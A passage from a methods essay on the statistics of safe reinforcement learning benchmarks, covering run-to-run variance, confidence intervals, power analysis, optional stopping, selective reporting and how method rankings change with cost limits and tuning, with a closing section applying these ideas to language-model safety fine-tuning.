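| 5 | 1.24 s | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.47 s | 12% | 14% |

Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five runs as small on most tasks, but going from five runs to 20 should still make the interval over 60% narrower. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 runs because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy. Each additional run could fail in the same way, which would increase the measured spread.

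On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and adding the next 17 increased the spread. An experimenter who stopped at three runs could not have detected the problem from the interval. The table shows how easily this happens. If one run in ten fails, three runs will include no failures 73% of the time. Even without failures, three normally distributed results have a 22% chance of giving a standard deviation less than half the true one.

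Tomilin and colleagues used ten runs for their main results, which gives a half-width of about 5% of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30% on three harder tasks. At a cost of 25, 5% is 1.25, several times the 0.2 gap on Point Goal between FOCOPS, which was over the limit, and PPO with a multiplier, which was under it. For a safety verdict, the half-width should be compared with the distance to the cost limit, not with the mean.

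### Why the run is the unit

A driving experiment by Tetteh and Fleming shows the problem with counting episodes instead of runs. They compared PPO with a multiplier to a version that adds a reward when a camera image looks safe. They trained each method ten times on the hardest level of the MetaDrive simulator and tested every policy on 50 episodes. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit. The catastrophe rate was 31.6% without the image reward and 19.4% with it, an improvement of 12.2 percentage points.

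The 500 episodes per method aren't independent, because the 50 episodes of each run all come from the same network. Catastrophe rates ranged from 14% to 60% across the plain method's runs, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points. Chance differences between test episodes alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 18 points for this improvement and a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, which understates the uncertainty.

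Statisticians describe this loss of information with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between runs. In terms of the run-to-run standard deviation B and the episode-to-episode standard deviation W, ρ = B²/(B² + W²). With m episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent episodes by a factor called the design effect:

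design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten runs of 50 episodes with ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 episodes give about as much information as 46 independent ones. More episodes per run would barely help, because the effective number with K runs can never exceed K/ρ, which is 50 here.

Tetteh and Fleming's published rates imply a smaller ρ, about 0.06 for the plain method and 0.04 for the other. The 500 episodes still provide only as much information as about 130 independent episodes for the plain method and 180 for the other. Tetteh and Fleming avoid the mistake by using a seed-level interval, which treats each run as one observation. It extends from 3.2 to 21.8 points, nearly twice as wide as the interval based on episodes.

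### Computing an interval from runs

The first step is to reduce each run to one number, such as its mean cost or its violation rate over the test episodes. The t formula above then gives the simplest interval. Papers often print "±" without stating whether the number after it is a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval. For three runs with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 4.6 and the half-width of the 95% interval is 19.9. Some papers also divide by K instead of K − 1 when they calculate the standard deviation, which makes it 18% smaller with three runs.

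The bootstrap avoids the assumption that results are normally distributed:

1. Draw K runs at random from the K available, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the mean of the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

To compare two methods, the experimenter draws separately from each and records the difference. Agarwal and colleagues extend the procedure to many tasks by drawing within each task and then combining the tasks. In their Atari study, the resulting intervals were good with ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three.

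On a single task, three runs are worse still. The chance that a bootstrap resample consists of the lowest run drawn three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest run to the highest. If outcomes are symmetric around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it in a quarter of experiments, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

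A permutation test assumes that the two methods produce the same distribution of results, so the method labels on the runs are arbitrary. It reassigns the labels in every possible way, and the p-value is the fraction of assignments in which the difference between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per method there are only 20 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided test. With five runs per method there are 252, and these minimums fall to about 0.004 and 0.008.

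The bootstrap and the permutation test can disagree, as they do on the easiest MetaDrive level. Catastrophe rates there were 10%, 12% and 20% in the three plain runs and 20%, 28% and 50% in the three runs with the image reward. Tetteh and Fleming report a bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points for the increase, which excludes zero. A two-sided permutation test on the same six numbers gives p = 0.20, though they acknowledge that an exact test could not have reached significance with so few runs. The bootstrap result deserves little weight here because its interval is too narrow for three runs.

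### Training again with nothing changed

Tetteh and Fleming also have unusually direct evidence of how much a result can change when an experiment is repeated. They trained a second set of policies to test a calibration of the image scores, but the program never applied the calibration in MetaDrive, so the second set had the same configuration as the first.

| MetaDrive level | Catastrophe rate, first set | Catastrophe rate, second set | Gap | p |
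|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 runs) | 25.2% (5 runs) | 7.5 points | 0.54 |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 runs) | 21.2% (5 runs) | 6.8 points | 0.43 |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 runs) | 27.6% (5 runs) | 8.2 points | 0.29 |

On the hard level, four training seeds appear in both sets. In the published results for single runs, the image reward averaged 23.0% on these seeds in the first set and 34.5% in the second. This gap of 11.5 points is almost as large as the claimed improvement of 12.2. The plain method averaged 30.5% on the same seeds, so the image reward looks better than the plain method in one set and worse in the other.

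Reusing a seed did not reproduce a run. The same was true on the racing track, where they repeated five runs of another configuration. In four of the five pairs, the costs differed by more than a factor of two in at least one epoch.

Tetteh and Fleming still defend the direction of the effect, but not its size. They argue that the seed-level interval from ten runs per method excludes zero, and that the repeated set is smaller and shares only four seeds with the first. Nine of the ten seeds also had a lower catastrophe rate with the image reward.

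The first part of this defence is sound, because a large gap between small sets of runs does not refute a difference between larger ones. Given the spread between runs, the difference between a set of ten and a set of five has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 8.2 points is unremarkable. The difference between two sets of ten has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of 12.2 points is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

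But the repeated runs are also evidence about the method. Including all 15 image-reward runs lowers the estimated improvement to 9.5 points. If the runs are treated as independent, the t formula gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 21. A reduction is still more likely than an increase, but the interval excludes zero only if the analysis leaves out five runs with the same configuration.

### Averages that hide unsafe runs

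Agarwal and colleagues recommend combining runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores, and in their Atari study it gave much narrower intervals than the median. These are advantages when the results are game scores.

For costs, the extreme results often matter most. Suppose eight of ten runs end with a cost of 20 and the other two with a cost of 200. The mean is 56, but the interquartile mean is 20, which is within a limit of 25. Up to a quarter of a method's runs can be arbitrarily unsafe without affecting the interquartile mean. If a benchmark pools the runs of eight tasks before trimming, the discarded highest-cost quarter could consist of every run on two of them.

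In the MetaDrive experiment, dropping each method's two highest and two lowest runs lowers the catastrophe rate only from 31.6% to 29.3% for the plain method and from 19.4% to 19.0% with the image reward. But it removes a run of the plain method in which 60% of episodes were catastrophes, and a run with the image reward in which 40% were. Somebody who trains either method once could get a policy that bad.

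The performance profile, another of Agarwal and colleagues' tools, is better suited to safety. It shows, for every threshold τ, the share of runs with a result above τ. If the results are costs, the profile's value at τ = d is the share of runs that break the limit. This share needs an interval too. By the bound in the earlier table, even if all ten runs stay within the limit, up to 26% of future runs could still exceed it.

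### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs should follow from the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. If both methods have a run-to-run standard deviation σ and n runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect Δ reliably, the experimenter needs this error to be small enough that

Δ ≥ (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n)

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second constant, z_β, is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of finding a difference of size Δ if it exists. Solving for n gives

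n ≈ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² × σ²/Δ²

With σ = 8 and Δ = 5, this requires about 40 runs per method. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Henderson and colleagues suggested such a power analysis as a guide, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. In language-model training, *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points would take about 99 runs per configuration.

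The same formula gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can detect. For σ = 8:

| Runs per method | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 40 | 5 |

The first two rows are optimistic because the formula treats σ as known, but σ is estimated from pilot runs and may be badly wrong. With five normally distributed pilot runs, the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Since n is proportional to σ², a plan for 40 runs could need anywhere from 14 to over 300. A cautious estimate of σ, or one based on an earlier study with many runs, is safer.

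Whether 40 runs per method and task are practical depends on the simulator. A PPO run takes 13 minutes in CRAX, so 40 runs take less than nine hours on one GPU. Each run in Spoor and colleagues' study took 23 core-hours, so 40 would take 920 core-hours.

When the full number is out of reach, some of the testing budget can often pay for more training. If a run costs c_run to train and an episode costs c_episode to test, the most precise estimate for a fixed total comes from

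m = √((c_run/c_episode) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

test episodes per run. For a training run of 10 million steps, test episodes of 1,000 steps and ρ = 0.2, that is 200 episodes. An experimenter who tests each policy on 5,000 episodes is spending a third of the total steps on testing and would do better with more runs. A separate estimate of rare violations may still justify a longer test of a few policies.

Comparing fewer methods also frees computing time for more runs. Shortening every run is riskier, because it can change which methods meet the limit. If there are still too few runs to rank the methods, the paper can report the interval and leave them unranked. Agarwal and colleagues urge publishing the result of every run, which lets later studies with the same setup add to the sample.

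### Adding runs until the result is significant

An experimenter who can't afford 40 runs may start with five, look at the result and add more if it is inconclusive. This is optional stopping, and it inflates false positives unless the test allows for it. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the experimenter tests for a difference after every batch of five runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm. After two tests the chance of at least one is 8.3%, which is less than 10% because the second test reuses the data from the first. For normally distributed results with a known spread, the chance grows as follows:

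| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If an experimenter keeps adding runs until a difference is statistically significant, with no maximum number of runs, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. Stopping early also exaggerates real differences, because the experiment ends when the measured difference happens to be large. The bias is harder to see if an experimenter adds runs only when a favoured method is losing, since readers will see only the final number of runs.

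Testing the data repeatedly as results come in is legitimate if the significance threshold is stricter. For example, with five equally spaced tests, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop procedure builds this correction into a permutation test. The experimenter fixes the batch size and the maximum number of runs in advance. In their example, each method starts with five runs. If the test does not find a difference, the experimenter runs each method five more times and repeats the test on all the data so far. The procedure stops when the test finds a difference or the number of runs reaches the maximum. AdaStop can compare several methods at once while limiting the chance of making any false claim across all the comparisons.

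In one demonstration of AdaStop with a maximum of 30 runs, five runs each were enough to show a difference between SAC and PPO on one robot task. On another task, it took ten runs to show that SAC beat TRPO, and the comparison of SAC with PPO found no difference even after all 30. AdaStop labels SAC and PPO as performing equally on that task, but it is safer to conclude only that 30 runs did not show a difference.

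The procedure has limits that matter for safety benchmarks. For small samples, its guarantee covers only the claim that two distributions differ, not that their means differ, so two methods with the same average cost but different spreads could produce a positive result. It also applies to one score on one task, so an experiment that stops when the rewards differ may leave the costs uncertain. Finally, five runs may be enough to show a clear difference, but they have a 59% chance of missing a failure that affects one run in ten. A safety benchmark can set a minimum number of runs to reduce this risk.

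### Dropped runs and best runs

A paper may also report only some of the runs that were made. Henderson and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the top few of several runs. If costs are normally distributed with a run-to-run standard deviation of 8, the best five of ten runs have an average cost about 5.9 below the true mean. A method with a true mean cost of 30 would then appear to have a cost of about 24 and meet the limit. Reporting only the best of five runs would lower the apparent cost by an average of 9.3. When several selected runs are reported, they would also vary less than the same number of random runs, so the interval would be too narrow as well as too low.

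Such rules can reverse a ranking even when every paper states its rule. The published scores for a method called CURL came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older method DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result, which showed that CURL's apparent advantage had come from the protocol. Fixing the training seeds in advance would prevent authors from picking favourable ones afterwards, but it would not show how a method performs with other seeds, and the fixed set may suit one method better than another.

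Some runs have to be left out. For one run, Tetteh and Fleming had saved only the untrained policy, a fault unrelated to how well the training had gone. They kept the run's training costs and published the average both with the run (40.7) and without it (37.6). Early endings also left one method in the same experiment with only one usable policy from three training runs, so its test cost of 127 has no measure of the variation between runs.

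A crash needs more care than a corrupt file because an unstable policy or unstable value estimates can crash training, and dropping those runs removes the method's failures from the results. The experimenter should count a crashed run as a failure unless the log shows an outside cause, such as a machine shutting down. If the cause is unclear, the experimenter can repeat the analysis with the missing run's cost set to a very high value to see whether the conclusion depends on that run.

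## Comparing two methods and testing whether the ranking holds

The ranking of two methods can reverse when only the rule for reading their results changes. Suppose an experimenter measures the cost of methods A and B at ten equally spaced checkpoints, with a cost limit of 25. For simplicity, assume the measurements have no error.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
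| A | 60 | 45 | 30 | 18 | 22 | 31 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 33 | 31 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 24 |

A's cost falls quickly and then swings around the limit. B's cost falls slowly and reaches the limit only at checkpoint 9.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 30 | 24 | B |
| Average over training | 30.4 | 29.9 | B |
| Mean excess over the limit | 7.4 | 5.0 | B |
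| Checkpoint 8 | 19 | 26 | A |
| Lowest checkpoint | 18 | 24 | A |
| Mean of the last three | 23.3 | 25.0 | A |
| Checkpoints above the limit | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | A |

A researcher could favour either method by choosing among standard measures. A small change to a measure can also reverse the ranking. Leaving out the first checkpoint as a warm-up period changes the training averages to 27.1 for A and 28.8 for B, which reverses their order.

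Some of the disagreement reflects a real difference between the methods. A exceeds the limit less often but by more, so B is preferable if training happens on a real machine and large violations do more harm. The final result is harder to judge because A's cost peaks every four checkpoints and B's is still falling by 1 per checkpoint. Over the last four checkpoints, A's cost averages 24.5 and B's averages 25.5, but a slightly longer run might put B ahead on that measure too.

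### Winners at different cost limits

The choice of cost limit can also change which method ranks first. In the March 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting the multiplier in a Lagrangian version of PPO: a fixed value, gradient ascent (their name for the plain update) and PID control. To find good fixed values, they trained policies on eight tasks with 25 multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted reward against cost. The upper edge of such a plot is the Pareto frontier, the highest reward available at each level of cost.

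They then trained all three versions with two cost limits per task: 10 and 25 for navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for tasks with a speed limit. This comparison used 480 of the study's 2,480 runs, and the frontiers used the other 2,000. Each result is an average over ten seeds and the last 5% of training (1.75 million steps). The winner is the version with the highest reward among those whose mean cost is within the limit.

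| Task | Winner at the lower limit | Winner at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Fixed | PID |
| Point Goal | Gradient ascent | None within the limit |
| Point Button | Gradient ascent | PID |
| Point Push | Gradient ascent | PID |
| Hopper Velocity | Gradient ascent | PID |
| Walker Velocity | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent |
| Half-Cheetah Velocity | PID | Fixed |
| Ant Velocity | PID | Gradient ascent |

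The winner changes on six of the eight tasks. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the slope of the frontier, which is how much the achievable reward rises with each extra unit of cost. On Point Circle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. On Hopper Velocity, it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A limit of 25 can therefore be stricter on one task than on another.

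Chance could also explain many of the changes. At least two versions met the limit in 11 of the 16 combinations of task and limit. The winner's reward was significantly higher than the runner-up's in only four of those 11, according to a t-test on the published means and standard deviations, and no task had a significant difference at both limits. In another four combinations, only one version met the limit, so it won regardless of its reward. The table shows that a study with only one limit per task could easily have reported a different winner. It doesn't prove that the limit changes which method is truly best, because the winner would also vary by chance among three equally good methods.

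One effect of the limit is too large to be chance. On Point Goal with a limit of 10, gradient ascent had a cost of 9.1, while PID control had a cost of 27.5 with a standard deviation of only 2.1. With a limit of 25, the costs were much closer, at 25.5 and 30.8. Testing only the higher limit would have hidden that this version of PID control barely responded to the limit. A likely reason is that its gains were set very low.

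### What a strict verdict does to noisy averages

On Point Button with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues mark PID control as feasible, with a mean cost of 24.85, and gradient ascent as infeasible, with a mean cost of 26.73. PID control therefore ranks higher, although gradient ascent earned slightly more reward (5.59 against 5.41).

The standard deviations across the ten runs were 8.39 for PID control and 2.30 for gradient ascent, so the seed-level 95% intervals for the mean cost are about 18.9 to 30.9 and 25.1 to 28.4, respectively. The means differ by 1.9, with an interval from about −4 to 8, so ten runs are too few to tell which version has the lower cost. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 170 runs per version.

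This case is not unusual. The study's comparison has 48 mean costs, each judged feasible or infeasible. For 29 of them, the 95% interval includes the limit, so the true mean could plausibly be on the other side.

If a method has a true mean cost of μ and its runs have a standard deviation of s, a comparison with K runs finds it feasible with a probability of about

Φ((d − μ) × √K / s)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With ten runs and a limit of 25, a method with a true mean of 26 passes 8% of the time if s = 2.3 and 35% of the time if s = 8.4. A strict verdict thus favours erratic methods when their true cost is slightly too high. When it is slightly below the limit, erratic methods fail more often than steady ones.

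More runs don't help if μ equals d, because the probability is then 50% for any K. This is common, because many methods use up the entire cost allowance. Suppose two methods both have a true cost equal to the limit, and the first earns more reward. Under the strict rule, the first method wins in half of all experiments, the second wins in a quarter, and neither wins in the remaining quarter.

Besides testing for significance, a benchmark needs to specify how large a violation has to be before it matters. On Point Goal, gradient ascent had a cost of 25.52 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so its interval lies entirely above the limit of 25. The violation is real, but it amounts to about half an unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode.

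CRAX summarises these verdicts as the percentage of tasks on which a method was safe. At the second difficulty level, Tomilin and colleagues rate PPO with PID control as safe on 50% of tasks, and a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward as safe on 38%. When the PID method failed, it exceeded the cost limit by only 0.2 to 1.5, while the other method exceeded it by 9 to 308, so their failures differed much more than the percentages suggest. If the limit were 27, the percentages would be 100% and 38%.

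Their count of wins also depends on the cost limit. The next table applies other limits to the same published means for all 24 combinations of task and level. As in the original, a printed cost equal to the limit counts as a failure. CRPO is the method that switches to reducing cost whenever its cost estimate is above the limit.

| Limit applied | P3O | FOCOPS | CRPO | Five other methods | No winner |
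|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 25 (original) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 26 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 27 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

P3O has the most wins in every row, so its first place does not depend on the exact cutoff. FOCOPS loses all six of its wins if the cutoff is one unit lower, because they all came from costs between 24 and 25. The lower cutoff is partly unfair to FOCOPS, which was trained to stay below 25 and would probably have had lower costs if trained with a limit of 24.

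A verdict with three outcomes would avoid most of these problems. The experimenter sets a tolerance, such as 2 units of cost, and adds it to the limit. A method is safe if its whole interval is below that sum, unsafe if the whole interval is above it, and undecided otherwise. By this rule, gradient ascent is safe on Point Goal, and both versions are undecided on Point Button.

### The reversal of CPO's ranking

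CPO's reputation changed between 2017 and 2019. Achiam and colleagues first tested it on tasks that reward simulated robots for running in a circle wider than the permitted area, or for gathering apples while avoiding bombs. They compared it with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of policy update. CPO's advantage was mainly during training, when the Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated, though that method usually met the limit by the end. For example, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose sharply. In most of the experiments, they plotted a more cautious version of the cost, which added a learned prediction of entering an unsafe state.

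On Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found the reverse, with a normalised violation of 0.593 for CPO and 0.026 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, though CPO earned over three times as much reward. Part of the Lagrangian method's low violation came from failing to learn. Its average reward was 0.0 on the six tasks with a four-legged robot, and a robot that makes no progress on its task has little opportunity to enter a hazard. But the reversal also held on the other 12 tasks, where the Lagrangian method did learn, with a violation of about 0.36 for CPO and 0.03 for the Lagrangian method.

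The difference in measures does not explain this either. The 2017 paper emphasised safety during training and the 2019 figure describes the end, but Ray and colleagues also reported the cost rate over the whole of training. That rate was also higher for CPO (0.646) than for PPO with a multiplier (0.245).

There is also no direct evidence that the choice of when to stop caused the reversal. An unlucky stopping point can distort a single run, but the 2019 averages cover 54 runs per method, so most of CPO's runs would have had to end at a bad moment for this to explain the reversal. The shared training budget may have been too short for CPO, but we can't tell from the averages alone.

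Differences in the tasks are a better-supported explanation. In Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium results, CPO met the cost limit on all six speed-limit tasks but exceeded it on 12 of 20 navigation tasks. OmniSafe reports a similar pattern after 10 million training steps, with CPO within the limit on all six speed-limit tasks and above it on all eight navigation tasks. CPO relies on predictions of the cost, and the random layouts in navigation tasks make the cost harder to predict. This supports Ray and colleagues' inference that their environments were harder than the earlier ones.

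The circle tasks, which resemble those from 2017, gave mixed results. In Ji and colleagues' table, CPO's cost with a four-legged robot called Ant was 1.07 times the limit, compared with 2.56 times for PPO with a multiplier. With the simplest robot, CPO had the higher cost, at 1.74 times the limit compared with 0.93.

The choice of Lagrangian method matters as well. CPO builds on TRPO, so TRPO with a multiplier is the closer comparison. It broke the limit on as many of Ji and colleagues' navigation tasks as CPO did, though by less on average:

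| Method | Navigation tasks above the limit | Average excess over all 20, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 57% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 12 of 20 | 35% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 6 of 20 | 23% |

The code is another possible cause. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with the starter code OpenAI released for Safety Gym. The table shows costs on Point Goal as multiples of the limit.

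| Code | CPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| OpenAI's starter code | 1.99 | 0.77 |

CPO is ahead with one library and behind with the other. With so few seeds, some of this difference may be due to chance. The comparison also covered a third code base and three more navigation tasks, and CPO exceeded the limit in all 12 combinations of code and task. The evidence that CPO tends to exceed the limit on navigation tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its rank against any particular method.

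Hand-tuning may also have helped the Lagrangian methods in 2019, and Ray and colleagues warned that their results might not show the best each class of methods could do. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) varied the learning rate of the multiplier for two Lagrangian methods, one on a task with a speed limit and one in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Both were sensitive to it, and the oscillating multiplier noticeably changed the learning curves. A direct test of whether hand-tuning helped in 2019 would need to give every method the same number of tuning runs.

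The 2019 version of CPO lacked the learned prediction of unsafe states, but this is a weaker explanation for its large violations in Safety Gym. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that the prediction brought CPO closer to the true limit, but that CPO nearly met the limit without it. At least on their tasks, leaving it out did not cause violations as large as those in Safety Gym.

One part of the 2017 result held up in later work. Ji and colleagues found that the cost of PPO with a multiplier swung more widely than CPO's, spending more time both far above and far below the limit. In OmniSafe's table, CPO's costs have the smaller standard deviation on all eight navigation tasks. On the first level of Car Button, for example, CPO had a cost of 38 with a standard deviation of 27, while PPO with a multiplier had a cost of 56 with a standard deviation of 90. CPO tends to be steadier in these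 comparisons, but its cost often settles above the limit.

### One changed setting in CRAX

CRAX offers a more controlled example of how tuning can change a ranking. PPO and several methods based on it use a clipping value to limit how much a single update can change the probability of an action. A smaller value sets a tighter limit. Tomilin and colleagues took most of their default settings, including a clipping value of 0.3, from a library tuned for unconstrained walking and running.

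They then changed one setting at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The table shows the reward on the easiest level of Point Push, with the cost in brackets.

| Clipping value | PPO with a multiplier | PPO with PID control | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 25.3 (24.6) | 31.4 (25.2) | 34.0 (25.3) |
| 0.2 | 74.7 (25.1) | 75.3 (24.9) | 66.7 (25.4) |
| 0.1 | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 82.1 (25.9) |

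FOCOPS, which does not use clipping, earned 50.3 with a cost of 24.2. That is well ahead of the other three methods at their default settings, but well behind them with clipping set to 0.1. Such a large change is unlikely to be due to chance. In two other experiments with the same default settings but longer runs, FOCOPS earned 52.8 and 64.3, still far below 81.

CRAX requires a cost strictly below 25, and under that rule the official winner would change with the clipping value. FOCOPS would win at 0.3, PPO with PID control at 0.2, and PPO with a plain multiplier at 0.1. At both 0.2 and 0.1, only one of the two PPO methods would meet the cutoff. The change from FOCOPS to PID control reflects a large gain in reward, but the change from PID control to the plain multiplier comes from cost differences of 0.2 between two methods with nearly equal reward.

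A fair comparison would tune FOCOPS too. In a separate sweep with 500 million steps, changing the setting that controls how far its policy can move in each update raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. That would close much of the gap. Other settings help some methods and hurt others. Raising the entropy coefficient, which encourages random exploration, from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the rewards of the three PPO-based methods to between 70 and 75 but lowered FOCOPS's reward to 29.3.

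The effect also depends on the task. On Point Goal, reducing the clipping value from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the three methods' rewards only from about 34 to 37. FOCOPS earned 36.8 on this task, so the four methods had nearly equal rewards when the other three used a clipping value of 0.1.

Reanalyzing existing runs can show whether a result depends on the reporting rule, such as the choice of checkpoint or smoothing window. Testing whether it depends on tuning requires new runs, so no reporting rule would have revealed how much the default setting reduced these methods' performance.

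### A sensitivity test for a ranking

A sensitivity test repeats a comparison under many reasonable reporting rules and counts how often the conclusion holds. It needs the cost and reward of every run at regular intervals, and proceeds as follows:

1. List several training budgets, smoothing windows and cost limits that a competent experimenter might have chosen.
2. Recompute the ranking for every combination, using all runs of both methods.
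3. Report the share of combinations in which each method is ahead, and which choices change the result.

The next table applies this to the two curves at the start of this section, with five budgets and three windows. Each cell gives A's cost, then B's.

| Window | Stop at 6 | Stop at 7 | Stop at 8 | Stop at 9 | Stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 31 / 28 | 28 / 27 | 19 / 26 | 21 / 25 | 30 / 24 |
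| Mean of last three | 23.7 / 29.3 | 27.0 / 28.0 | 26.0 / 27.0 | 22.7 / 26.0 | 23.3 / 25.0 |
| Mean of last five | 29.2 / 31.4 | 25.8 / 29.6 | 23.6 / 28.2 | 24.2 / 27.0 | 25.8 / 26.0 |

A has the lower cost in 12 of the 15 cells, and all three exceptions use a single checkpoint. B therefore wins at the end of training only when the last checkpoint is used alone, and A's cost was near a peak at that point. A's lead is also fragile in some cells, since the gap in the last one is only 0.2.

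A method can have a lower cost than another and still exceed the limit. The next table counts which methods pass in those 15 cells if the limit moves by one unit in either direction.

| Limit | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both pass | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 26 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

At every limit, A is the only method to pass more often than the other method is. But in most cells both pass or both fail. If both pass, the strict rule would have to rank them by reward, and if both fail, it would rank neither as safe. Overall, A usually has the lower cost, but neither method reliably meets the limit.

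With several runs per method, the test should also account for differences between seeds. The experimenter can draw a bootstrap sample of runs from each method, recompute the whole grid, and repeat this many times. Each cell then shows how often A leads. A cell where A leads in 55% of samples is practically undecided, even if A has the better average. Drawing whole runs preserves the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints.

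Neighbouring cells use many of the same checkpoints, so 12 cells out of 15 are far from 12 independent confirmations, and the share of cells is not a probability. The share also depends on which rules the experimenter includes. In the example, adding more single-checkpoint rules would help B, and longer windows would help A. Fixing the grid before the results are known prevents this kind of selection, and publishing every cell lets readers apply their own weights.

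Cutting a curve short can give different results from training with a smaller budget. Some programs gradually lower the learning rate to zero by the planned end of training. At 6 million steps, a run planned for 10 million steps then has a different learning rate from a run planned for 6 million. CRAX keeps the learning rate constant, so its curves are suitable for this test.

Recounting passes at a limit of 24 or 26 shows whether a verdict was close, but not how the methods would behave if they had trained with those limits. To find that out, the experimenter has to train them again, as Spoor and colleagues did. They recommend limits from both steep and flat parts of each frontier, such as 15 and 40 for Point Goal and 50 and 150 for Point Button. Their own comparison didn't use most of these limits, so it doesn't show which update would win at those.

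Tomilin and colleagues also retrained PPO with a multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell much more when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they loosened it from 25 to 35. Two methods that look equal at 25 could therefore differ greatly at 15.

The compute needed for retraining depends on the simulator. Spoor and colleagues' comparison at two limits took 480 runs, or about 11,000 core-hours. In CRAX, comparing two methods at three limits, with ten runs for each method at each limit, would take 60 runs per task, or about 13 hours on one GPU if both methods train as fast as PPO.

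Some published work applies several reporting rules to the same runs. Tomilin and colleagues compute training efficiency and cumulative violation from their existing training curves, and BiGym 2.0 reports both the best checkpoint and the mean of the last five. Neither varies the budget, window and limit together. The two CPO papers don't make such a comparison in their main results either. Rescoring the original runs would be the most direct way to find out whether stopping choices contributed to the reversal.

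## Making the same choices in the safety training of language models

Safety results for language models usually come from fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on new examples or with a new reward. The choices are the same as for simulated robots, but the terms differ.

| Term | Simulated robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One training from one seed | One fine-tuning from one seed |
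| Training budget | Environment steps | Epochs or updates |
| Episode | One attempt at the task | One response to a prompt |
| Violation rate | Share of episodes over the cost limit | Share of responses that a judge labels harmful or misaligned |

An epoch here is one full pass through the training examples. The judge is usually another language model that reads each response and labels or scores it. Language-model tests have an extra source of error because a judge can mislabel or misscore a response, whereas a simulator counts unsafe steps exactly.

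### Error from training, sampling and the choice of prompts

Apart from the judge's mistakes, chance affects the measured share of harmful responses in three ways. Training variance comes from the seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Sampling variance comes from the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely word, but at higher temperatures the same model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. Prompt error arises because a benchmark's prompts are only a sample of what users might ask.

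Suppose an experimenter makes K fine-tunings and tests each on the same N prompts, with m responses per prompt. Let B be the standard deviation between runs, Q the standard deviation between prompts in how often they draw a harmful response, and W the typical standard deviation between repeated responses to one prompt. The standard error of the average is then about

√(B²/K + Q²/N + W²/(K × N × m))

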